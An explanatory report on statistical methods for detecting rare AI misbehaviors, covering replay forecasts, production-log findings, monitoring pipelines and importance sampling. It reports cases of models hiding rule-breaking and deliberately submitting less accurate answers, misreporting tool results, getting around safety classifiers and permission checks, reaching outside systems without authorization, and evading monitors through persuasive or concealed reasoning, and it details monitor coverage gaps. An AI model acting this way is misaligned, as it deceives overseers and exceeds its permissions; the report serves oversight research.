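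Three of the existing tests' six misses were on extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the tests predicted no change. With only 13 changes, the 95% interval for replay's accuracy runs from 64% to almost 100%, even if the changes are independent. Among changes of any size, replay was right on 20 of 27 and the existing tests on 16. Across all tracked behaviors, including dishonesty, replay was right on 84% of changes of at least 1.5-fold.

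Predicting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so half the forecasts were too high or too low by more than that. The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts as rates per 100,000 replies. The last two columns compare each forecast's error with the error from assuming that GPT-5.2's rate would not change.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2 logs | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 logs | Forecast error | Error if unchanged |
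|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating things its reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Inventing or misstating tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6-fold | 2.2-fold |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3-fold | 2.6-fold |

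Overall, replay's forecasts were no better than assuming that nothing would change. The researchers had chosen to score each forecast by how likely it made the actual number of cases. Replay scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviors but slightly worse on average, and the average difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.66). Among the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, though, replay had the smaller error for 8.

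The average score depends mainly on common behaviors because they produce the most cases, so it is a poor guide to how well replay forecasts rare ones. Without the first behavior in the table, the average would have favored replay. Extremism, at 4.6 per 100,000, had about a seventieth as much effect on the total as that behavior.

The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, with a forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 and an actual rate of 35.2. Chance can't explain the gap, since 200,000 replies at the actual rate would contain about 70 cases. The researchers then replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This kept the model and the openings the same as in the logs, so any large difference had to come from the simulated environment. They concluded that the environment was the main source of most of the largest errors, and that with a perfect environment the largest remaining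 error would have been about 2.5-fold. The problem was probably that the replay system generated replies differently from the live product, which OpenAI has since fixed.

More replays do not reduce this kind of error. An analyst who compared the GPT-5.2 logs with the GPT-5.4 replays would have concluded that calculator hacking had become six times rarer, when it had become three times more common. Comparing one simulation with another is safer because errors that affect both models equally cancel out.

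Improving the simulation also changes the forecasts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published just before the model's release, forecast that 99.9534% of replies would not break the harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000. After the release, but before looking at the logs, OpenAI used a more realistic simulation to revise the forecast to 36.5 per 100,000. The rate in the logs was 63.4.

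### Variation within a release

The researchers also calculated weekly rates for the three earlier models. The typical behavior varied more within a single release than from one release to the next, but the largest changes happened between releases.

Part of this variation may reflect changes to the product, because OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments while each model was in use. Users' requests also changed over time, so the variation doesn't show that an unchanged model's behavior drifts by itself. The researchers suggest that replaying only the most recent conversations might give better forecasts.

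Some of the weekly variation must also be due to chance. GPT-5's 200,000 conversations cover 14 weeks, or about 14,000 a week. Its rate of unsafe self-harm replies was 5.6 per 100,000, so a week's sample would contain 0.8 cases on average, and neither a week with none nor a week with three would be unusual.

For someone who has only the logs, a difference between two releases is therefore weak evidence that the new model behaves differently. Even a difference too large to be due to chance might have appeared without a new release.

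### Testing two of the reported changes

The published tables give rates, not case counts, so testing for a change requires estimating the counts. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, unsafe self-harm replies fell from 5.0 to 3.7 per 100,000, or from about 10 cases in 200,000 replies to about 26 in 700,000. Extremist content rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000, or from about 2 cases to about 32.

If a behavior's rate had not changed, each case would have a 2/9 chance of coming from GPT-5.2, which supplied 200,000 of the 900,000 replies. For self-harm, ten or more of the 36 cases would then come from GPT-5.2 about 27% of the time, so the two-sided *p*-value is 53%. The data are compatible with no change, but also with a large change in either direction, since the 95% interval for the rate ratio runs from 0.35 to 1.7.

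If the rate of extremism had not changed, two or fewer of the 34 cases would come from GPT-5.2 about 1.1% of the time, which gives a two-sided *p*-value of 2.2%. That would be significant at the 5% level if extremism were the only behavior tested, but the Bonferroni correction for 20 behaviors lowers the threshold to 0.25%, so the rise is not significant.

These counts may be too low, however. The sample sizes are numbers of conversations, while the rates are per assistant turn, meaning per reply. Two of the published rates imply that the number of replies was larger:

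- GPT-5 produced extremist content at a rate of 0.1 per 100,000 replies. A single case in 200,000 replies would already be 0.5, so there must have been at least about 670,000 replies.
- For GPT-5.2, one table gives raw rates and another adds half a case to each count to avoid rates of zero. In a sample of 200,000, this would raise every rate by 0.25 per 100,000. But the rate for sexual content is 88.7 in both tables, so the sample must have been larger than 500,000.

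The table repeats the tests with 500,000 replies for GPT-5.2 and 700,000 for GPT-5.4.

| Behavior | Cases if GPT-5.2 had 200,000 replies | Two-sided *p*-value | Cases if GPT-5.2 had 500,000 replies | Two-sided *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 10, then 26 | 53% | 25, then 26 | 36% |
| Extremism | 2, then 32 | 2.2% | 4, then 32 | 0.014% |

With the larger sample, the rise in extremism easily meets the corrected significance threshold of 0.25%, while the fall in self-harm is still compatible with no change. The conclusion about extremism therefore depends on a sample size that the study does not state clearly. A report on rare behaviors should give the number of cases and the number of units examined, as well as the rate.

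Even if the rise in extremist content is real, the new model may not be its main cause. In the replays, GPT-5.4 produced extremist content 1.6 times as often as GPT-5.2, compared with 5.6 times in the logs. The gap could come from changes in what users asked, from an unrealistic simulation or from chance. If the GPT-5.4 forecast used about 200,000 replays, it was based on only about two cases of extremist content.

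The low rate for GPT-5 also limits how high the judge's false-positive rate could be, since false positives are part of the total. If the judge flagged only one reply in 670,000 for extremism, its false-positive rate on that traffic was probably below seven per million. This is much lower than the one per 10,000 assumed in the earlier examples, though it may not hold for other behaviors. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.6 card that the labels may be less precise for rare behaviors.

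With the sample sizes in OpenAI's table, a test has 80% power to detect a doubling in a behavior's rate from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 only if the earlier rate is at least 6 per 100,000, or 12 per 100,000 with the correction for 20 behaviors. Detecting a doubling from one per million with the same power would take samples about 60 times as large, or 12 million and 43 million replies, without the correction.

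### Replaying public conversations

Outsiders can replay public chat logs, though not OpenAI's private ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, sampled about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset from 2023 and 2024. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies, labeled these for 19 behaviors, and compared the rates with those in OpenAI's logs.

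The old WildChat conversations were surprisingly informative. In the main study's analysis of three of the models, forecasts based on WildChat had an average error of 2.4-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time. But individual forecasts could be far off, with a range that contained 95% of them extending to errors of about 11-fold.

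Forecast errors for the six behaviors most closely tied to agents, such as misreporting what a tool returned, were about 37 times as large as those for the other behaviors. WildChat contains little agentic work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

A behavior has to occur about three times per 100,000 replies to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 replays. WildChat has about 1 million conversations, so replaying all of them would produce, on average, only about one case of a one-per-million behavior. An outsider could generate several replies to each opening, but this would not add situations missing from the conversations.

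### Later releases and coding agents

OpenAI used replay again for GPT-5.6 Sol, comparing simulations of the new model and GPT-5.5 on the same conversations. It reported four apparently significant changes, including a 40% rise in forbidden sexual content, from about 50 to 70 per 100,000. Each test allowed a 10% chance of a false alarm, and OpenAI did not correct for the number of tests. If it tested about 20 behaviors, as in the earlier study, two of the four changes could easily be false alarms.

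OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation so much that the new measurements were not comparable. Replacing a judge causes the same problem in long-term monitoring.

Replay is harder for agents because their actions change files and other systems. OpenAI replayed about 120,000 of its employees' Codex transcripts, using a language model to simulate the tools' responses. It then used another model to distinguish the real transcripts from the replays. That model picked the replay as the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had little information. The rate rose to 49.5%, compared with 50% for guessing, when the simulator had the original transcript, the code and past tool responses.

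OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. With 54,000 tasks per model, a halving is detectable only if the older model misbehaves in at least one task in 1,150, according to the formula for separate samples. Pairing might lower this minimum rate somewhat. If a behavior occurs in one task per million, the expected number of cases in 54,000 tasks is about 0.05.

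Fewer flags may also mean that the monitor missed more cases. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's cases but only 60% of Astra's, half as many flags would mean that the actual rate had fallen by only a third.

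## What companies have found in their own logs

OpenAI's replay study tracked 20 behaviors that its researchers had listed in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published findings about behaviors that were not listed in advance or were far rarer. Few of these accounts give both the number of cases and the number of interactions examined, which limits what outsiders can conclude.

### A rise in the word "goblin"

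In November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1, OpenAI investigated complaints that the model was oddly overfamiliar. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the investigators were checking for particular verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the release, and "gremlin" by 52%.

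OpenAI gives no absolute counts, but detecting rises of this size takes few cases. The 175% rise in "goblin" is a rate ratio of 2.75, and the formula for comparing two periods requires an expected baseline count of about 10 to detect it. For "gremlin", the required count is about 73. Even if only one reply per million had mentioned goblins, ChatGPT's traffic in June 2025 would have supplied ten baseline cases in about six minutes. A program can also search for a word without a judge's errors. The rise in "goblin" could have been detected from the available data if someone had been counting the word.

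An operator could count every word instead. With 100,000 words and a Bonferroni correction, detecting a 175% rise takes about 42 expected baseline cases instead of 10, which is still very few. Deciding which alerts matter would be harder, because many words become more common for harmless reasons, such as the news or a new product, and the monitor would correctly flag those rises too. OpenAI had the 175% figure in November and did not find it especially alarming at the time.

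The explanation came months later, after GPT-5.4 brought a bigger rise. OpenAI found that the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", a personality setting that told the model to be playful. This setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions. Dividing mentions by responses in each group gives the ratio of their rates:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

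Responses written under the Nerdy setting mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. With a gap this large, a change in users' settings can look like a change in the model. If the setting's share of responses had doubled from 2.5% to 5%, total mentions would have risen by 66% without any change to the model. Removing the setting lowers total mentions, and OpenAI attributes a drop in mentions in GPT-5.4 to retiring Nerdy in mid-March.

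But the model had also changed. During training, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. As mentions rose in training samples with the Nerdy instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. The logs helped OpenAI decide where to look, but it needed training records to explain the rise. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, so the habit carried over. GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy setting.

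Goblins were also easy to notice because the word is odd and visible in the reply, so users and employees reported them. But a user can't report a mistake that a reply successfully hides.

### A rise with no established cause

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which Anthropic's model Claude might lead users to false beliefs, make moral judgments for them or take over their personal decisions. They call this disempowerment potential. Their rates and their trend come from different datasets.

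The rates come from 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai between December 12 and 19, 2025. The counts in the table are approximate, calculated from the published shares.

| Finding | Share of conversations | Conversations out of 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Severe vulnerability in the user | about 1 in 300 | 5,000 |
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% | 1,140 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 720 |
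| Signs that the user had taken an action at odds with their own values | 0.018% | 270 |

Severe potential to distort moral judgments or actions was less common, at one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 conversations. With hundreds of cases, chance adds little uncertainty. For example, the 95% interval for the last row is 0.016% to 0.021%.

Errors by the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, could matter much more. On a four-level scale, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is reasonable agreement for common behavior, but it can't confirm a rate of 0.076%. If the judge wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 1,300 as severe, its mistakes alone would produce that rate. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

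They also looked for signs that users had made moral judgments that conflicted with their own values. They found none in the December sample, although the study's other dataset did contain such cases. By the rule of three, the December result would put the rate below two per million. That bound covers only users who express recognition of harm in the same conversation, not those who regret a judgment a week later.

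Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude.ai conversations for only a limited period, so Sharma and colleagues studied changes over time using conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which the company keeps for longer. They sampled 563,612 of these from October 2024 to November 2025, about 43,000 a month except in the last, incomplete month. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, most clearly after May 2025, but stayed below 10%.

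The trend is unlikely to be due to chance. At a rate of 1%, a month's sample contains about 430 cases, with a standard deviation of only 5% of that number. The researchers used the same classification system for every month, so a change in the classifier doesn't explain the trend either. The rise began at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, so the new models are an obvious possible cause.

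Sharma and colleagues nevertheless do not attribute the rise to any model. It built up over several months, whereas a new model would likely cause a sudden change at its release. Sensitive topics also became more common in the rated conversations, but this can't fully explain the rise, because the rates rose within those topics as well. The users discussing those topics may have changed. People may have become more willing to tell Claude about their difficulties. Different people may also have started giving ratings. For example, as models make fewer basic errors, users have fewer failures to complain about, so personal conversations make up more of the feedback.

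The published ratings allow a partial check on this last possibility. Thumbs up rose from 75.7% of ratings in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, and conversations with disempowerment potential were more likely than average to receive one. Even if every such conversation had received a thumbs up, this growth alone could have raised their share by at most 11% (83.7 / 75.7 = 1.11). It can't explain a larger rise, but a change in who gives a thumbs up still could.

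OpenAI's method replays a single reply, so it would probably capture only part of this problem. In most of the conversations that could distort beliefs, the potential for distortion grew as the user built on Claude's earlier replies.

There are also too few rated conversations to study very rare behavior. If a behavior occurs once per million conversations, the rated conversations from all 14 months would contain 0.56 cases on average.

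### Cover-ups in fewer than one transcript per million

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic used internally and shared with a limited group of outside users, reports a much lower rate. In a few cases, earlier versions of the model broke a rule and then tried to hide it. One had obtained an answer by a forbidden method, and its written reasoning discussed making sure that the answer it submitted was not too accurate. Anthropic's automated monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its coding agent, Claude Code, and no clear case involving the final version.

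The card gives this rate but not the number of cases or transcripts behind it. At an observed rate below one per million, one case would mean more than a million transcripts, and three cases would mean more than 3 million.

Judging whether the final version is less prone to cover-ups requires knowing how many of its transcripts Anthropic monitored. Suppose the earlier versions' true rate was 0.5 per million and Anthropic monitored a million transcripts from the final version. If the final version had the same rate, there would still be a 61% chance of finding no cases.

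The exact test gives how many clean transcripts are needed to show that the rate fell. If the rate had not changed, the probability that all *k* cases came from the earlier versions would be those versions' share of all transcripts, raised to the power *k*. The table shows how many transcripts the final version's log must contain to reduce this probability to 2.5%.

| Cases involving earlier versions | Clean transcripts needed from the final version |
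|---|---|
| 1 | 39 times the earlier log |
| 2 | 5.3 times |
| 3 | 2.4 times |
| 6 | 0.85 times |
| 10 | 0.45 times |

If the earlier versions had three cases in 4 million transcripts, for example, the final version would need about 9.7 million transcripts without a case. With only 3 million, Anthropic could say the final version's rate was below one per million, but the earlier versions' observed rate was also below that.

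Anthropic has other evidence of improvement. During internal use, it observed a few dozen significant incidents of various kinds, nearly all involving earlier versions of the model. It adjusted the model's training in response. Suppose there were 36 incidents and two involved the final version. If the final version had accounted for half of the internal use, chance could not plausibly explain so few. If it had accounted for a tenth, there would be a 29% chance of seeing two or fewer even without any improvement.

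### How much the monitoring could have missed

The rate also depends on the monitoring system, which Anthropic describes in a separate risk report on Mythos Preview. One monitor read the model's reasoning and output for most internal users of the common agent tools. A second monitor, which also received the preceding session, checked a quarter of the actions taken with those tools and a much smaller share of other traffic.

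Checking a quarter of the actions covers more than a quarter of the misbehavior, because each check also includes the earlier part of the session. If nine more actions follow a bad one, the second monitor has a 94% chance (1 − 0.75^10) of reviewing it. If the bad action is the last in the session, the chance is 25%, unless the first monitor flags it.

Each monitor flagged about 1% of the traffic it checked. For the second monitor, another automated stage discarded 95% of the flags, and software then summarized the rest and selected the most worrying. Researchers read about 50 sessions a week. At these rates, a million checks would leave about 500 flags, of which perhaps one would be a cover-up, so whether researchers see it depends largely on which flags the software selects.

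There is little evidence about the later stage's recall. When Anthropic added five transcripts of staged misbehavior to a day's traffic, the stage surfaced four, which gives a 95% interval for recall from 28% to over 99%. The stage also missed two real incidents in which Mythos Preview had accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. Anthropic thinks it missed them because it focuses on more dangerous kinds of behavior.

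While the model was in internal use, Anthropic changed the second monitor to reason before giving its verdict. The share of traffic it flagged rose from 0.3% to 1%, and it caught more of the misbehavior in most tests. A more sensitive monitor should find more cover-ups, so the absence of cases in the model's final version is a little more convincing. Anthropic also regularly changes the later-stage filters without measuring the effect on recall, which could have risen or fallen as a result.

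### Upper limits in later system cards

Anthropic's later system cards also report results from internal monitoring. They give rates per completion, which is a single output from the model. An agent's session usually contains many completions.

| Model | Behavior | Published limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Getting around restrictions to complete a task | fewer than 100 per million completions |
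| Opus 5 | Getting around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or trying to access a service illegitimately | fewer than 100 per million completions |
| Mythos 5.1 | Getting around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, or starting other agents with the checks turned off | fewer than 100 per million completions |

Anthropic also reports in the Opus 5 card that the model's rate is comparable to that of Mythos 5. The limit for Mythos 5.1 comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model and Claude Fable 5.1, which have the same weights.

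The behavior could become 45 times as common, rising from 2 to 90 per million, without changing the published upper limit of 100 per million. Anthropic could probably detect a much smaller shift from its own counts. If the rate were 50 per million, detecting a doubling would take about 470,000 completions from each model.

Different units make comparisons even harder. For related kinds of concealment and dishonesty in Mythos Preview, Anthropic gives limits of 10 per million interactions, one per million transcripts and two per million completions. If a transcript contained 50 completions, two cases per million completions could mean as many as 100 per million transcripts, so the limit of one per million transcripts would be far stricter even though the numbers look similar.

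The traffic Anthropic monitors has also changed. When it published the Mythos Preview risk report, its offline monitoring covered only a minority of agents' work in sandboxes (computers isolated from other systems). The monitoring left out most evaluations and all reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the monitoring now covers most other forms of agentic use inside the company.

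### Incidents that the first search missed

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told in the test instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic found three such incidents by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet.

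In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic discovered that another set of tests had also had internet access. Transcripts from that set contained a fourth incident, from January. The first search missed it because the set had not been identified as relevant. Neither a more accurate judge nor a larger sample of the transcripts already selected would have found it.

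Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including those from security research, other evaluations, training runs and agents working for other agents. A first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed these. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

The four incidents involved seven test runs, because one model attacked the same target in four separate runs. The first search found six of the seven runs, a rate of about 43 per million transcripts. In the larger search, which covered 481 million transcripts, the rate was 0.015 per million, or one in 69 million. The rates differ so much because few transcripts in the larger search gave a model the same opportunity.

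Neither figure measures how often such behavior occurs when customers use Claude. The transcripts came from testing and training. The models in the incidents had been told to break into a target and were running without the cyber safeguards used in released products. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use.

The seven runs are not independent events either. All took place in tests built by the same outside partner, and all required a configuration error. An analyst could reasonably count seven runs, four incidents or one faulty set of tests. If they count as one independent event, the 95% interval for the expected count is 0.03 to 5.57, so the incidents give only a rough idea of how many to expect in future testing. Isolating the tests properly would remove the opportunity for such incidents without making the models any safer.

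Anthropic searched the whole collection, so the number of incidents it contains has no sampling error. Any uncertainty comes from the search's recall. The search found all four known incidents, which puts its recall above about 40% (the lower end of a 95% interval). At 40% recall, a search that found four incidents would have missed about six more. That estimate is pessimistic for similar incidents, but recall could be worse for different ones. For example, the first stage could have missed an incident that left no sign of internet access in the transcript.

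Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Monitors that read the model's written reasoning caught two but missed the one that Anthropic finds most concerning, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Recall measured on ordinary cases may therefore overstate recall in cases where a model gives a convincing justification for its actions.

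### Traffic without recorded flags

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractor traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the recording of flags. The traffic consisted of around 133 million exchanges, generated by about 50,000 people working through outside vendors on the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback.

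The main concern here was misuse by people, but the statistical problem is the same for a model's behavior. For eleven months, a chart of recorded flags from these platforms would have shown zero whatever happened. Normally, 133 million exchanges without a case would put the rate below 0.023 per million, but with recording turned off, they gave no information about the rate. A simple safeguard is to send known test cases through every source of traffic and check that they appear in the records, which would have revealed this problem on the first day.

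Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it could judge them later. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the users had written, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them. All but 62 of the other 440 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful responses. Staff read those 62, plus 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

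Dividing 1,197 by 133 million would not give a valid rate, because 1,197 is a number of transcripts and 133 million is a number of exchanges. If a random sample of 30 transcripts from a group of 378 contains none that are concerning, as many as 34 in the group could still be concerning, at 95% confidence. This uncertainty matters because Anthropic acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors, as The Next Web reports. Reading the remaining 348 transcripts would have taken 29 hours at five minutes each.

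Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, but that finding it made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". Its February risk report did not cover these platforms. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low.

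## Experiments that estimate rates too low to sample directly

All the methods so far count cases from logs, replays or staged tests. When a behavior occurs once per million responses, nearly all of the effort goes into responses that don't show it. But a language model assigns a probability to every token it might write next. Researchers who can see these probabilities, or alter the model's weights, can estimate how likely a behavior is before they observe it.

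A log usually records one response to each prompt. If someone ran the same prompt many times, some share of the responses would show the behavior. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this share the prompt's elicitation probability. The behavior rate is the average elicitation probability over the prompts users send, so very different models can have the same rate. For example, the rate is one in a million both for a model in which every prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behavior and for a model in which one prompt in a million always produces it and the rest never do.

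If an analyst can compute elicitation probabilities, a single prompt reveals the first model's rate. In the second model, the analyst still has to find the one bad prompt, so computing probabilities doesn't reduce the number of prompts needed. Real models presumably lie in between. Suppose the elicitation probability is one in 1,000 on one prompt in 1,000, and zero on the rest. The rate is again one per million, and detecting a doubling by counting cases takes 23.5 million responses from each version of the model. If an update doubles the share of risky prompts, an analyst who can compute the probabilities needs only about 23,500 prompts per version, which include 23.5 risky ones on average. If the update instead doubles the probability on each risky prompt, the analyst can give both versions the same prompts. A sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one risky prompt, on which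 the doubling is plain.

An analyst can compute the probability of one exact text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, which takes a single pass through the model. But a behavior such as deceiving a user can take countless forms, so its probability is harder to compute and usually has to be estimated.

### Extending the highest probabilities to more prompts

Jones and colleagues forecast the highest elicitation probability among many prompts from a much smaller set. They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

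ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that among the highest scores, the share *S* of prompts that score above ψ often follows

ln *S*(ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*

The score that one prompt in *n* exceeds is then

*Q*(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*) / *a*

and the corresponding probability is e^(−e^(−*Q*(*n*))). Under this formula, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. In an invented example, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−9, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^−6. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 9 to 6. If the pattern continues, it will be 4 for one prompt in 10,000 and about 2.7 for one in 100,000, which is a probability of 0.2%.

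The researchers estimate *a* and *b* from only the ten highest scores, and a small error in the slope matters more the further the line is extended. If the score rises 30% faster or slower than the line predicts, the 0.2% in the example becomes 0.8% or 0.04%.

In the main experiment, the behavior was giving a specific sentence of instructions for making or handling one of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each substance and computed the probability of that sentence under Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. They then used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and compared each forecast with the computed value.

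The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of the study, reports that forecasts from 900 to 90,000 prompts were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Forecasts of how many prompts would exceed a given probability were off by about six- to sevenfold on average. The longest forecasts, which covered up to three orders of magnitude, estimated the chance of at least one case among as many as 500,000 prompts. Their average error was 20-fold when they were made from 1,000 prompts.

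The method did better on more common behavior. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues estimated the probabilities by sampling at least 100 responses to each prompt and checking for a keyword. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. In another test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that option were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

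An operator could run this kind of test on each new version before release, with a few thousand prompts. But errors of six- to 50-fold would hide a doubling of the rate unless they affected both versions equally.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, divide the forecast error into several parts, one of which comes from chance in the highest scores. The usual rule for estimating how rare each of these scores is makes the fitted line too steep on average, so forecasts tend to be too high. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, an earlier version of the analysis, calls this the favorable direction for safety. This tendency also fits the results of Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts were too low only 34% of the time.

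The other parts depend on the model. If the true relation is curved instead of straight, the forecast can err in either direction. If the evaluation set lacks a rare kind of prompt that causes much worse failures, the forecast will be too low. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example from a game in which users try to extract a password from a model. Adversarial prompts, optimized by computer, made up 0.32% of the prompts. A set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of them, in which case the line describes only the milder attacks. The 891 prompts that represented deployment almost always included some.

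The same problem arose with real messages. Schwarzer and Niekum took WildChat prompts marked as toxic and computed the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

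An update can change both the curvature and the kinds of prompt that cause failures, so these errors may not cancel when two versions are compared. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that forecasts become more accurate. In the password game, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold. They warn that a model trained this way could also lower its scores without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply.

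### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws responses from a different model that shows the behavior often, then corrects for how much more likely that model was to write each one. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that the original model writes response *x*, and let *h*(*x*) be 1 if the response shows the behavior and 0 otherwise. The elicitation probability is the sum of *P*(*x*) × *h*(*x*) over all possible responses. Multiplying and dividing each term by *Q*(*x*), the probability of the same response in the other model, changes nothing:

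*p* = Σ *Q*(*x*) × [*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*)

The original model's rate of the behavior equals the average of *P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*) over responses sampled from the other model, with responses that don't show the behavior counted as zero. Here *P*(*x*) and *Q*(*x*) are the probabilities that the original model and the other model, respectively, give response *x*. In an invented example, the original model gives a harmful response once per million tries, in one of two forms, and a less safe variant does so half the time.

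| Response | Original model | Less safe variant | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 999,999 per million | 50% | 2.0 |
| Harmful, type A | 0.8 per million | 10% | 0.000008 |
| Harmful, type B | 0.2 per million | 40% | 0.0000005 |

A sample of 1,000 responses from the variant contains about 100 of type A and 400 of type B. The estimated rate is (100 × 0.000008 + 400 × 0.0000005) / 1,000, or one per million, with a standard deviation of 7% of that rate. Direct sampling would need about 180 million responses to match that precision.

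Comparing two versions takes even less work, because one set of responses can serve both. The analyst computes *P*(*x*) under each version and changes nothing else. A judge labels each response once, so any mislabeled responses are the same in both estimates.

False positives can still badly distort the estimate. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless response with a weight of 2 among the 1,000, the estimate rises by 2,000 per million. Averaged over many samples, false positives add as much as they do in direct sampling, but here they add it in rare, large jumps. A reviewer should therefore check the flagged responses with the largest weights first.

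The example works because the variant often produces both kinds of failure. Suppose it instead produces type A only once per 10,000 responses and type B half the time. Then 90% of samples of 1,000 responses contain no type A failures and give an estimate of about 0.2 per million, which is five times too low. If one type A failure appears, its large weight raises the estimate to about 8 per million. The average over many samples is still correct, but most samples give an estimate that is too low and looks precise.

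### Testing importance sampling on language models

Wu and Hilton (2024) began this line of work in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* with a deliberately simple problem, estimating how often a small model outputs one particular token after a random prompt. The models had one, two or four layers, and the prompts were random strings of tokens drawn from eight distributions, such as computer code or Spanish words. The models always chose the most likely token, so all the randomness came from the prompts.

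Wu and Hilton estimated the ground-truth probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random prompts through each model for every distribution. They then tested each method on 256 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, allowing it only 65,536 runs of the model. The ground truth is itself imprecise at the lowest rates, because a token with a probability of one in a billion has an expected count of only 4.3, with a standard deviation of about 2.

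Two of the methods use importance sampling on the prompts, which makes tokens that push the model toward the target more common. The other two use activation extrapolation, which needs no example of the rare output. The better of these takes the model's final internal state for each prompt, splits it into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. It then counts how many of the resulting artificial states, 4.3 billion from 65,536 originals, would produce the target.

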